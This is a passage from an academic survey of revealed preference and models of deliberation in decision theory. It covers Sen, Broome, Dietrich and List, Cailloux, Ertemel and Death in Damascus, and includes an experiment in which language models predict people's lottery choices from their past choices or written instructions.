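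Because of cases like this, Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing rather than the last apple in the basket, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her behaviour is easy to understand, yet it violates the weak axiom because adding a second apple leads her to choose the one she would otherwise refuse.

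We could redescribe what she refused as "taking the last apple", which is a different option from "taking one of two apples". Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original description of the options and add the norm to the model. They represent a norm as a list of pairs of a menu and an option that the norm forbids anyone to take from it. The guest's choice then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. Since politeness forbids her to take the last apple, we can't infer from her leaving it whether she would like it, and her choices no longer conflict.

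The two repairs fit the same choices but describe the guest's deliberation differently. After redescription, she weighs the apple against her manners and prefers to go without. In Bossert and Suzumura's model, she may want the apple more but not treat it as available. Because they place no restriction on what a norm may forbid, a modeller could make any record of choices count as consistent by positing a norm against everything the guest did not take. The modeller therefore needs separate evidence for the norm, such as whether other guests leave the last apple.

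In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what the chooser believes. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, but prefers staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. She learns from the longer menu that the house has cocaine. A model that includes her beliefs can explain both choices without changing her ranking of outcomes.

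The modeller can also be wrong about how the chooser sees the options. Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the employer thinks A is the better candidate, but the employer took the top file without reading either. Because of cases like this, Thoma accepts that even a behavioural modeller has to consider beliefs when describing the options.

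Some violations can be explained without redescribing the options, because they come from a systematic way of choosing that doesn't maximise a single ranking. Rubinstein and Salant's traveller first crosses out any hotel that another on the list beats on both stars and price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B beats hotel C on both, and her second rule makes her prefer A to B and C to A. From A and C she takes C. When B joins the list, she crosses out C and takes A, so adding a hotel she doesn't choose has changed her choice between the other two. Her procedure is still testable, because if adding B once makes her switch from C to a hotel other than B, she must never take C from any list that includes B. The modeller can also work out from her choices which hotels she regards as beaten and how she ranks the rest.

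### How much detail an option needs

The coffee drinker in Thoma's example makes coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting, although both drinks are available on both days. If her flatmate describes her options as "coffee" and "tea", she appears to prefer each to the other. Indifference can't explain her choices, because on either day, if he had mislaid the drink she wanted, she would have looked for it rather than make the other.

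So he adds the meeting and the caffeine to the description. To cover other mornings, he would probably also have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, how late she is, and whether she wants to impress a guest who drinks tea. Economists face the same problem with apples and oranges when the season or the price of another fruit changes.

Thoma doubts that people have such rankings in mind, because choices are consistent only when the options include everything that can affect the choice, and people's likings are mostly for simpler things, such as the taste of coffee. Thoma argues that people could still choose consistently without consciously weighing anything, since they may have learned to avoid harmful inconsistencies or evolved mechanisms for doing so.

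Hausman agrees that the axioms require very detailed options and goes further than Thoma. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on the size of his dinner, whether he is on a diet, and how likely the ice cream is to drip on his suit, so strictly he would have to rank complete states of the world. But Hausman treats context independence as an idealisation that a modeller needs only for the case at hand. The flatmate can stop at splitting each drink into two options, according to whether staying calm matters that day. These options are still coarse and will sometimes mislead him, but they may be good enough for what he wants to explain.

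Hausman also denies that choices are more detailed than mental preferences. The flatmate sees only coffee on one day and tea on the next. Even after recording many mornings, he would probably be surprised if a sore throat led her to make tea on a day without a meeting.

This second reply works if preferences are observed choices. Thoma also counts hypothetical choices, and these presumably cover sore throats whether or not anybody has thought of them. But either kind of modeller has to write down a finite list of features and will leave some out. When modelling deliberation, it is natural to start with the features the agent considered. If her choices still conflict, something she did not consider, or did not mention, is probably affecting them.

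### Redescription without limits

Adding features to the options can make the axioms too easy to satisfy. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when offered mountaineering or home, he chooses mountaineering because staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences form a cycle. If we split staying at home into "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains", we can remove the cycle by ranking the first highest and the second lowest.

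That seems fair to Maurice, but the same method works for anyone. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes him consistent as well. If the description of every option includes the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus. No two choices can then conflict, so no choices can violate the axioms.

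Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* uses this result against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. A Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference are irrational. But if redescribing the options can remove every such pattern, a moderate Humean can't call any preferences irrational.

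Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can let people draw whatever distinctions they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Broome calls a difference that justifies a preference a *justifier*. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Herb presumably has none, since having Volkswagen as an option doesn't change what he will earn from Fiat. This keeps transitivity from being an empty requirement, but a Humean can't accept it, because it makes some preferences irrational on their own.

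Filipović's main objection is that justifiers are hard to identify. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for turning down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way he can reasonably care about, which is the question the rule was supposed to answer.

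James Dreier tried to help the Humean with a different test. If Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above the mountains, he should also prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face that choice, but he can imagine it, and if he would choose the mountains, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović replies that Herb could easily have the imaginary preferences he needs to pass the test, and that his choices would look no less circular.

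Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that the test can also fail people who seem as reasonable as Maurice. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but for her, Rome changes with the menu, because going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Imagining home without cowardice therefore shows nothing about her. One could test every such comparison, but that would be a lot to ask of her.

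Mamou holds that decision theory assumes the description already contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to determine when a description is good. Filipović objects that Herb's feelings about Volkswagen are relevant to Herb, and suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

None of these rules settles whether Herb is rational. A modeller who only wants to describe Herb can treat a new feature like an adjusted utility, and keep it only if it helps to predict other choices. For example, if Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should also find it hard to back out of a parachute jump. If Herb's feeling about Fiat and Volkswagen doesn't help to predict any other choices, splitting Fiat into two options only relabels his choices.

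### Budgets in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments make testing easier because the experimenter sets the budgets and fixes the options in advance. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 25 decisions each to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each decision, participants divided a budget between two accounts at an exchange rate that varied. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each account had an equal chance. The computer drew the budgets at random, so many of them crossed.

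The efficiency index averaged about 0.88, so the experimenters had to shrink people's budgets by about 12 per cent on average to remove every conflict. Richer and better educated participants scored higher, and so did younger people and men. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the economists accounted for various other differences between households. This correlation doesn't show that choosing consistently increases wealth.

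Two later studies used random assignment. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues (2018) followed up a programme in Malawi that had given randomly selected schoolgirls a year of financial support for their education. Four years later, these students scored higher on consistency than those outside the programme. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income American households to be surveyed just before or just after payday, and found no difference in the quality of their decisions about risk. Schooling seems to affect consistency more than a few days' shortage of cash does, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

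Someone can score high and still choose badly. A person who put everything into the first account every time would satisfy the generalized axiom. But whenever the first account was the more expensive one, he could have had more money at the same odds by putting everything into the second. Choi and his colleagues caught such cases by adding to the record a copy of each decision with the two accounts swapped. This treats 40 tokens in the first account and 40 in the second as the same prospect, which they are for anyone who cares only about money and odds. A participant who simply liked the first account would be consistent when the options are described by account, but inconsistent when they are described only by money and odds.

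### Preference reversals

Budget experiments recover a ranking from one kind of question. A modeller can also ask people what an option is worth to them, and the answers ought to produce the same ranking. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that they often don't. One of their pairs of bets was the following:

- The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
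- The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several such pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot. For example, someone might choose the safe bet but ask $4 for it and $5 for the long shot. If both prices are accurate, the long shot is as good to her as $5 and the safe bet is as good as $4, so she prefers the long shot to the safe bet, even though she also prefers the safe bet to the long shot.

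The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that this result had no bearing on economics. They suspected, among other things, that the students had too little reason to take the questions seriously, so they ran the experiment with and without real stakes. Participants who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them. The opposite reversal was much rarer in both groups, so random error can't explain the pattern.

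Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that intransitive preferences, the obvious explanation, seldom cause these reversals. They also had people choose between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices. Someone who says that the long shot is worth $5, but takes $4.50 rather than play it, has overpriced it. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, and intransitive choices for only about a tenth. People seem to focus more on the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose.

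This matters for Mira's utilities because asking her to match the museum with a gamble resembles asking her for a price. If her modeller had instead offered her choices between the museum and gambles with fixed odds, he might have got a figure other than 60. He could remove the conflict by treating "a gamble when asked to match it" as a separate option, but then her answers would no longer help him predict what she chooses.

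### Choices or written instructions

People who delegate decisions to AI systems can convey their preferences by describing them or by giving examples of their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf, and then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. Participants had reason to write the instructions carefully, since the AI system's choices could determine their bonus. The experimenters gave a participant's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and the written instructions to another copy, and had each predict the participant's later choices.

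The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent, a small but statistically clear difference. With no information about the participant, the model was right 65 per cent of the time, so the instructions added six percentage points and the choices nine. Two past choices helped as much as the instructions, unless they were easy ones in which almost everyone would choose the same lottery. A standard expected utility model fitted to each person's 13 choices was right 75 per cent of the time, about as often as the AI system.

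The problem seems to lie in people's writing rather than in the limits of language. When Claude wrote the instructions, using the participant's 13 choices, a copy that saw only those instructions was right 73 per cent of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude referred more often to expected value, while people wrote more about the highest prize and the chance of winning.

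Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people whose behaviour departed from expected utility. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to a 4/5 chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 1/5 chance of the larger prize to a 1/4 chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so an expected utility maximiser would choose the same prize in both. This pattern violates the independence condition but not the weak axiom, because it can still belong to a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries. Among participants who showed no such effects, Ellis and Huang found no significant difference between the two methods. Each additional effect was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are more complex and therefore harder to put into words.

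The scoring favours choices to some extent, because Ellis and Huang measured success by how well each method predicted further choices. If a participant had a habit she disapproved of, her past choices would have reflected it, and her instructions to avoid it would have counted as wrong. The experiment shows that choices are better evidence than instructions of what people will choose. A modeller who takes preferences to be judgements could accept this result.

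Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of them and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. When asked which method the AI system should use, only 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing. The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two models differed in how often they followed a person's words over her past choices. When they received both and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent.

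## Modelling how reasons produce a ranking of actions

The expected utility model in Ellis and Huang's experiment predicted people's choices without representing what they thought about while choosing. Mira's modeller can likewise fit a ranking to her choices, but to represent her deliberation he needs to know how much of it decision theory already covers.

### Conforming to decision theory without applying it

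In *Deliberation and Decision*, Philip Pettit (2010) argues that decision theory neither requires nor excludes deliberation. An agent *conforms* to the theory if her beliefs, preferences and choices fit together as it requires, whatever the cause. She *applies* it only if she uses it to work out what to do. An animal with good instincts could conform without deliberating. People can also stop, consider the reasons for each option and change what they do, so deliberation may be how they conform.

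Deliberation controls a choice *actively* when the agent goes through the considerations and chooses because of them, as Mira did for weeks. It controls a choice *virtually* when habit produces the choice, but the agent would have stopped to think if habit had led to a choice the considerations did not support. Thoma's half-asleep coffee drinker seems to be an example, since if she had had an important meeting, she would have remembered it and switched to tea. Virtual control lets a model of deliberation cover many more choices, but the modeller can't observe it when the agent simply follows her habit, so he has to know what she would have done in other circumstances.

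Pettit also thinks it is a mistake to deliberate by computing one's own utilities. When Mira deliberates, she thinks about features of the jobs, such as the museum's steady salary or the friends she would work with at the start-up. Her utilities describe how much she favours each outcome given these features, so they are facts about her rather than about the jobs. She has no reason to work at the museum just because it is worth 60 to her. A desire can sometimes be relevant, as when a smoker wonders how to get rid of a craving, but it is then one consideration among others.

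Mira can still use her table to see that, on the values she gave, a 0.6 chance of success favours the start-up. But if she looks at the 68 and the 60 and still thinks the museum is better, she has to think about the jobs again to decide whether to distrust her reaction or the figures.

### Preferences as judgements

The philosopher Richard Bradley gives deliberation a more direct place in the theory in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, breaks his view down into three claims about preferences among *prospects*, which are any possibilities an agent might evaluate, including actions and outcomes:

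- Preferences are judgements about which prospect is more desirable, all things considered.
- They are more basic than numerical utilities.
- They are the only attitudes that directly constrain what it is rational to choose.

Bradley's deliberator, like Pettit's, examines her options rather than her desires. She is trying to find out what is desirable, and she may be wrong. But when she has to choose, she has only the judgements she has reached, so Bradley thinks rationality can require only that she keep them consistent and act on them. Thoma accepts that what rationality requires of someone depends only on her state of mind, but denies that preferences are the only part of it that matters.

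One of her objections concerns how the agent describes the options. Suppose someone decides whether to take an umbrella without considering rain, although she has beliefs about the weather and thinks it highly relevant. She may judge consistently between the options as she has described them, act on that judgement, and still choose irrationally. Bradley might reply that rain is relevant because including it would change her preference. But if she must already have a preference between the fuller descriptions to know this, using simpler ones saves her no effort. If it is only a preference she would have if she considered rain, she may be unable to work it out from the attitudes she starts with.

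Thoma also argues that people reason from attitudes to properties, which are different from attitudes to prospects. A woman shopping for a boat may find mahogany beautiful but dislike the prospect of owning a mahogany boat, because any that she could own would probably leak or have bankrupted her. Mahogany still counts in favour of each boat she looks at. (Pettit agrees that people evaluate options by their properties, but thinks these attitudes reduce to patterns in their attitudes to prospects.)

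On Thoma's alternative, a preference corresponds to the judgement that an agent's own reasons support, whether or not she has made that judgement. Suppose the woman dislikes everything relevant about one boat and likes everything relevant about another, but judges the first better. It would be irrational for her to buy the first, because her overall judgement only sums up her reasons and is not a further reason. Incomplete preferences are also rarer on this view, because her reasons may favour one boat before she has compared the two.

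Thoma seems right about where deliberation starts, but her notion of preference is better suited to assessing choices than to explaining them. If Mira's reasons favoured the start-up but she had never drawn that conclusion, a preference in this sense could not have moved her to act. Thoma's notion also depends on some rule for deriving a ranking of prospects from attitudes towards properties, and she grants that little has been said about what that rule is.

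### Dietrich and List's weighing relation

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer one such rule. A property, in their model, is something that an alternative either has or lacks. The agent's *motivational state*, M, is the set of properties that currently matter to her preferences. Her *weighing relation*, written ≥, ranks sets of properties. She weakly prefers x to y in state M exactly when the properties in M that x has weigh at least as much as those that y has:

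x ≽ y in state M ⇔ {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

M can change over time, but the weighing relation stays fixed. Suppose that for weeks Mira cares whether a job is interesting and whether she would work with friends. On the evening before the deadline, she starts to care about a secure salary too.

| Option | Its properties | Those that count before that evening | Those that count that evening |
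|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Interesting, with friends | Interesting, with friends | Interesting, with friends |
| Museum | Interesting, secure | Interesting | Interesting, secure |
| Stay put | Secure | None | Secure |

Let her weighing relation rank the sets as follows:

{interesting, secure} > {interesting, with friends} > {interesting} > {secure} > { }

Before that evening she ranks the start-up first, the museum second and staying put last. Once security counts, the museum moves above the start-up. She has learned nothing new about either job, and she weighs the sets of properties exactly as she did before. (The basic model leaves out uncertainty, so the start-up's risk appears here only as the lack of a secure salary.)

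Compared with a bare ranking, the model adds a reason for each preference and a prediction of how the ranking will change when different properties matter. Dietrich and List derive it from two axioms:

- If two alternatives have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If more properties become motivating but neither of two alternatives has any of them, the agent's preference between those two stays the same.

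So when security starts to matter to Mira, this cannot change how she ranks the start-up against, say, insecure freelance work.

Dietrich and List prove that an agent's rankings across all her motivational states satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them. They assume that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share. To see why this matters, suppose the agent compares x with y in state M and x′ with y′ in state M′, and that x has the same motivating properties as x′, and y the same as y′. Moving from the state containing only what M and M′ share to M adds no property that x or y has, so by the second axiom she ranks x and y the same way in both states. The same holds for x′ and y′ in M′. In the shared state, the first axiom makes her indifferent between x and x′, and between y and y′. She therefore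 ranks x against y in M just as she ranks x′ against y′ in M′, so each pair of property sets gets only one ranking.

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List 2013) describes a diner who seems to violate the second axiom. He prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux, his attitude to food becomes more sophisticated, and he prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another property, the sophistication of the food, must have become motivating at the same time. This is plausible, but as with redescribed options, the modeller needs separate evidence for the added property, such as whether the diner now also chooses differently between two vegan restaurants.

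### Reasons that cycle

The weighing relation does not have to be transitive, even if the agent's preferences are transitive in every motivational state. Dietrich and List show this with three cars, each of which has two of three properties:

- The Hummer is fast and big.
- The Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly.
- The Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly.

A buyer might weigh "fast" above "big", "big" above "environmentally friendly", and "environmentally friendly" above "fast". If all three properties motivate him and he gives every pair of them the same weight, he is indifferent between cars that each have exactly two, and his ranking of those cars does not reveal the cycle. If cars with exactly one of the properties were also on the market, he would have to rank them in a cycle.

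The cycle can also arise if what matters to him depends on which options he is comparing. Suppose comparing the Beetle with the Hybrid makes him think only about speed and size, so he prefers the Beetle. Comparing the Hybrid with the Hummer makes him think about speed and the environment, and he prefers the Hybrid. Comparing the Hummer with the Beetle makes him think about size and the environment, and he prefers the Hummer. Maurice's preferences about Rome, home and the mountains may have a similar source, since cowardice occurs to him only when the mountains are an option. The model can therefore describe, without splitting the options, how a conflict between choices arises, though it doesn't show that the conflict is reasonable.

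### New reasons or new information

An economist might prefer to explain Mira's changes of mind by new information. This works for the change in her second week, when she heard about the large customer, but less well for the one brought on by the fright, because the fright didn't change her estimate of the start-up's chances.

The economist could reply that Mira did learn something that evening, namely how badly she sleeps when her income is at risk. One can redescribe many changes of preference as changes of belief if one describes the outcomes finely enough. Dietrich and List doubt that this works in general. An agent who changes her mind only by updating probabilities must already have given some probability to everything she later comes to consider. Evidence also rules possibilities out for good, so updating can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two rankings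 as the situation changes. And a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that the appeal of wine would reverse his preference once he was inside, although he would learn nothing new there.

The two explanations imply different preferences for Mira once her fright has passed. If she learned something lasting about how she copes with risk, she should still prefer the museum. If security mattered to her only while she was frightened, she should wish she had signed with the start-up. Her modeller would have to ask her during the fright and again afterwards, and check that she had received no news in between.

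Such tests require more than the two axioms. According to Dietrich and List, a full specification would state which motivational states are possible, which observable situations produce them, and what the weighing relation is. An assumption about one of these can be enough to make the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference at any one time, so someone who distinguished nine would refute the model.

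None of the three is directly observable, and the model does not specify what makes a property motivating, which is a question for psychology. The agent might only need to have the concept of the property, or she might have to pay attention to the property or understand what it involves. A policy maker may know that invading an oil-producing country means war, but give this no weight because she does not grasp what war is like. Nor do Dietrich and List claim that the agent consciously consults her weighing relation. It may represent her judgements about which sets of properties are better, or only her dispositions to prefer one alternative to another. Meacham and Weisberg's objection to representation theorems therefore applies here too, because a weighing relation can fit Mira's rankings even if she did no weighing.

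The fixed weighing relation also rules out some changes of mind. If managing other people counts as a drawback for Mira whatever else is true of a job, no change in what she pays attention to can make it an attraction. But people sometimes come to enjoy what they used to avoid, and a modeller would have to represent this as a change in the weighing relation, which the theory does not explain.

### Choosing which reasons count

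Mira did not choose to be frightened, but people sometimes decide what to take into account. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) builds on Dietrich and List's model to represent such decisions. For example, an employer might realise that a candidate's race has been affecting whom she hires, disapprove, and decide to ignore it from then on. In the model she has a *meta-preference*, a ranking of the sets of attributes she might treat as relevant. Whenever she becomes aware of some attributes, she can add them to the relevant set or remove them from it, and she adopts the highest-ranked set she can reach this way.

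This explains why the ranking changed, but it adds more parts that the modeller can't observe. He sees the candidates' attributes and, under the paper's demanding assumption, the employer's choices from every possible menu in every period. He has to infer from these which attributes are relevant, which ones she has become aware of, how she ranks combinations of them, and what her meta-preference is.

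Choices alone cannot always show whether someone ignores an attribute or considers it and is indifferent. Two employers may both be indifferent between Black and non-Black candidates who are otherwise alike, one because she thinks race has no effect on productivity and the other because she refuses on principle to consider it. If both learn of an affirmative action policy, the first may start to favour Black candidates while the second may change nothing. A modeller who had described both only as "indifferent to race" would not have predicted this difference. Boissonnet and colleagues can avoid the problem by assuming that an employer is never indifferent between different combinations of relevant attributes, so her choices reveal exactly which attributes are relevant.

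Under that assumption, the employer's choices would refute the model if they depended at first only on education, then on education, experience and race, and finally only on education and experience. To make the first change she must have been aware of both experience and race, so she could have added experience alone. Adding both showed that she ranked the three attributes together above education and experience, but dropping race later showed the opposite ranking. An employer who came to regret having considered race would change her choices in the same way, and such regret is surely common among people who deliberate about their own reasons. The model excludes it because the meta-preference never changes.

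### Preferences that survive counterarguments

Olivier Cailloux and Yves Meinard, who work on methods for helping people make decisions, distinguish a person's *shallow* preference, held before hearing any arguments, from a *deliberated* preference, which holds up against counterarguments. Cailloux (2023), in *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, makes this distinction precise using the example of teachers deciding whether to use a flipped classroom, where students study the material at home and work on it in lessons.

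The model contains a set of arguments and, for each teacher, the option she would favour after hearing any sequence of them. An argument is *decisive* for a teacher in favour of an option if she favours that option whenever the argument is the last or second-to-last one she has heard. This means the argument convinces her and no single reply changes her mind. An option is her deliberated preference if some argument is decisive in favour of it. She cannot have two deliberated preferences, because if one argument were decisive for flipped classrooms and another against them, she would have to both favour and reject flipped classrooms after hearing the two arguments in a row.

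Alexis favours flipped classrooms at first, rejects them after argument 1, and favours them again after argument 2. If argument 2 always has this effect on her and no single reply undoes the effect, the argument is decisive for her. Olivier favours flipped classrooms if he hears argument 1 and then argument 2, but rejects them if he hears the arguments in the reverse order. Neither argument is decisive for him, and if no other argument is decisive for him, he has no deliberated preference.

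This distinguishes Mira's deliberated preference from her last preference before she acted. Her last preference was for the museum, but it may have depended on which worry happened to come to mind last. Suppose a friend had pointed out that she could look for a secure job in two years' time, but could join a new company only now. If that point would have kept her in favour of the start-up whatever anyone said next, the start-up was her deliberated preference even though she signed with the museum.

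Decisiveness is hard to test because it depends on all the sequences of arguments a person might have heard, and we can observe only one growing sequence per person. Once Alexis has heard argument 2, we can't make her forget it to see how she would have reacted to argument 1 alone. Cailloux shows that if there are at least two arguments, no observations can verify a theory that lets us infer anything about someone's deliberated preference from her reactions.

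Some theories can still be refuted. If a theory says that every teacher favours flipped classrooms after hearing argument 1 alone, one teacher who does not would refute it. But if the theory is that Alexis would favour them after hearing argument 1 alone or after hearing argument 2 alone, we can test only one of the two cases on her. We could test the other on a different teacher, but this helps only if we assume that both teachers would react alike. The modeller also has to choose the set of arguments, which Cailloux treats as a normative choice rather than something to discover.

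### Choices before and after fuller deliberation

Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, needs far less information about what goes on in between. He considers someone who chooses once in the ordinary way and once after a prompt to think harder about one kind of consequence. In his example, a household can either replace a working car or keep it and give more to charity, and the prompt draws attention to consequences in the afterlife. The options, the facts and the ranking of the options on each of two dimensions stay the same. The model then makes three assumptions:

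- *Path independence*: within each mode, the agent makes the same choice from a large menu as she would by splitting it into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing between the winners. This gives her one strict ranking in each mode.
- *Dominance*: in ordinary choice between two options, she never takes one that is no better on either dimension and worse on at least one.
- *Directed revision*: if the prompt reverses her choice between two options, the new choice is strictly better on the emphasised dimension.

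Suppose Mira ordinarily ranks the museum first, staying put second and the start-up last. For the coming year, staying put is best, the museum second and the start-up worst. For her career in ten years' time, the start-up is best, the museum second and staying put worst. A friend now asks her to think ten years ahead.

An ordinary comparison is *protected* if its winner is at least as good as the loser on the emphasised dimension. Ertemel proves that the rankings Mira could have after the prompt are exactly those that preserve every protected comparison. Her only protected comparison is the museum over staying put. Three of the six possible rankings preserve it, and they differ only in whether the start-up comes first, second or last. So if all three options are available, we can predict that she will not stay put, but not whether she will choose the museum or the start-up.

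If the prompt changes her choice, the new option must be better for the ten years and worse for the coming year. If her friend follows with stronger and stronger prompts, each further change must go in the same direction, so she can never return to an option she has abandoned while the menu stays the same.

To test the model, we add her choices after the prompt to the protected comparisons and look for a cycle. Suppose she chooses the start-up over the museum and, on a different menu, staying put over the start-up. Each choice is permissible on its own, but together they rank staying put above the museum, which contradicts the protected comparison. With the ordinary ranking and the ten-year ranking fixed, choices after the prompt are consistent with the model if and only if there is no such cycle. The ordinary ranking must also respect dominance.

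A cycle does not show which assumption failed. The friend might have changed Mira's beliefs about the start-up, the modeller might have got her ten-year ranking wrong, or she might choose inconsistently after the prompt. The rankings on the two dimensions are the main hidden parts of the model, and the modeller has to find them without relying on the choices he uses to test it, for instance by asking Mira beforehand.

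In return, he does not need a weighing relation or a list of motivating properties. But he also learns less about her deliberation than he would from Dietrich and List's model, because Ertemel's model does not determine how large the gain in ten years must be to outweigh the loss this year. A change in the predicted direction also would not show that Mira had thought more carefully. A friend who kept mentioning next month's rent could push her the other way, and the same theorem would apply with the two dimensions swapped.

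## Modelling deliberation when the expected choice changes what is best

The prompt to think ten years ahead came from Mira's friend, but deliberation can also produce new information by itself. A driver choosing between two roads may believe that most other drivers reason much as he does. If he leans towards the bypass, he has reason to expect it to be busy, so the main road looks better. But if he then starts to lean towards the main road, he should expect that one to be busy instead. Mira's table did not have this problem, because her inclination to join the start-up was not evidence about its chances.

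### Death in Damascus

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned an old story into a decision problem of this kind. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier from reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. Whichever city he expects to choose, he has reason to think that the book names it and that he would be safer in the other.

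Suppose that Death's prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the man ends up in, and that survival is worth 10 to him and death 0. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities he should use. *Evidential* expected utility uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. *Causal* expected utility uses the probability of each state without supposing any act, where the states are features of the world that the act cannot affect.

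- Evidential: V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state)
- Causal: U(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act, state)

On the evidential calculation, the man has a 0.1 chance of survival in either city, and each city is worth 1. If the journey to Aleppo takes 1 off its value, Aleppo is worth 0 and he should stay. These figures do not depend on what he expects to do.

Causal decision theorists object that he cannot change what is in the book by choosing a city, so he should ask how likely each entry is and go to the city that the book probably does not name. But his best evidence about the entry is what he is likely to do. Suppose he thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability 0.6. Death will then be there with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. If travel is free, Aleppo is worth 0.42 × 10 = 4.2 and Damascus 0.58 × 10 = 5.8, so he should stay in Damascus. But if he became certain that he would stay,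 Damascus would be worth only 1 and Aleppo 9.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, suggested that agents should choose based on the beliefs they expect to have once they have decided. An option is *ratifiable* if it has the highest expected utility assuming the agent has chosen it. Neither city is ratifiable, so a requirement to choose a ratifiable option does not help the man decide.

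The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out a more serious problem, which is that the only ratifiable option may be a terrible one. Schwarz (2014), in *Back to ratificationism?*, illustrates this with a black box and a white box, whose contents depend on what a nearly perfect predictor expected you to do:

| Prediction | In the black box | In the white box |
|---|---|---|
| You open the black box | $2 | $1,000,000 |
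| You open the white box | $1,000 | $1 |
| You open neither | Nothing | Nothing |

You may open one of two boxes, or open neither and receive one cent. Whichever box you decide to open, you will think the other contains more. If you decide to open neither, you will think both are empty and be content with your cent. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option, although you could be almost sure of getting at least a dollar by opening either box.

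### Revising the probability of one's own choice

Skyrms's alternative, which he developed most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), is to model the changes of mind themselves. The model keeps track of *act probabilities*, the probabilities that a deliberating agent gives to its own choice of each option. In each round of deliberation, the agent does the following:

1. It works out the probability of each state from the act probabilities.
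2. It uses these to calculate the causal expected utility of each option.
3. It averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability of choosing that option. Skyrms calls the result the *status quo*. It is what the agent currently expects to get out of the whole problem.
4. It raises the total probability of the options that are better than the status quo and lowers that of the rest.

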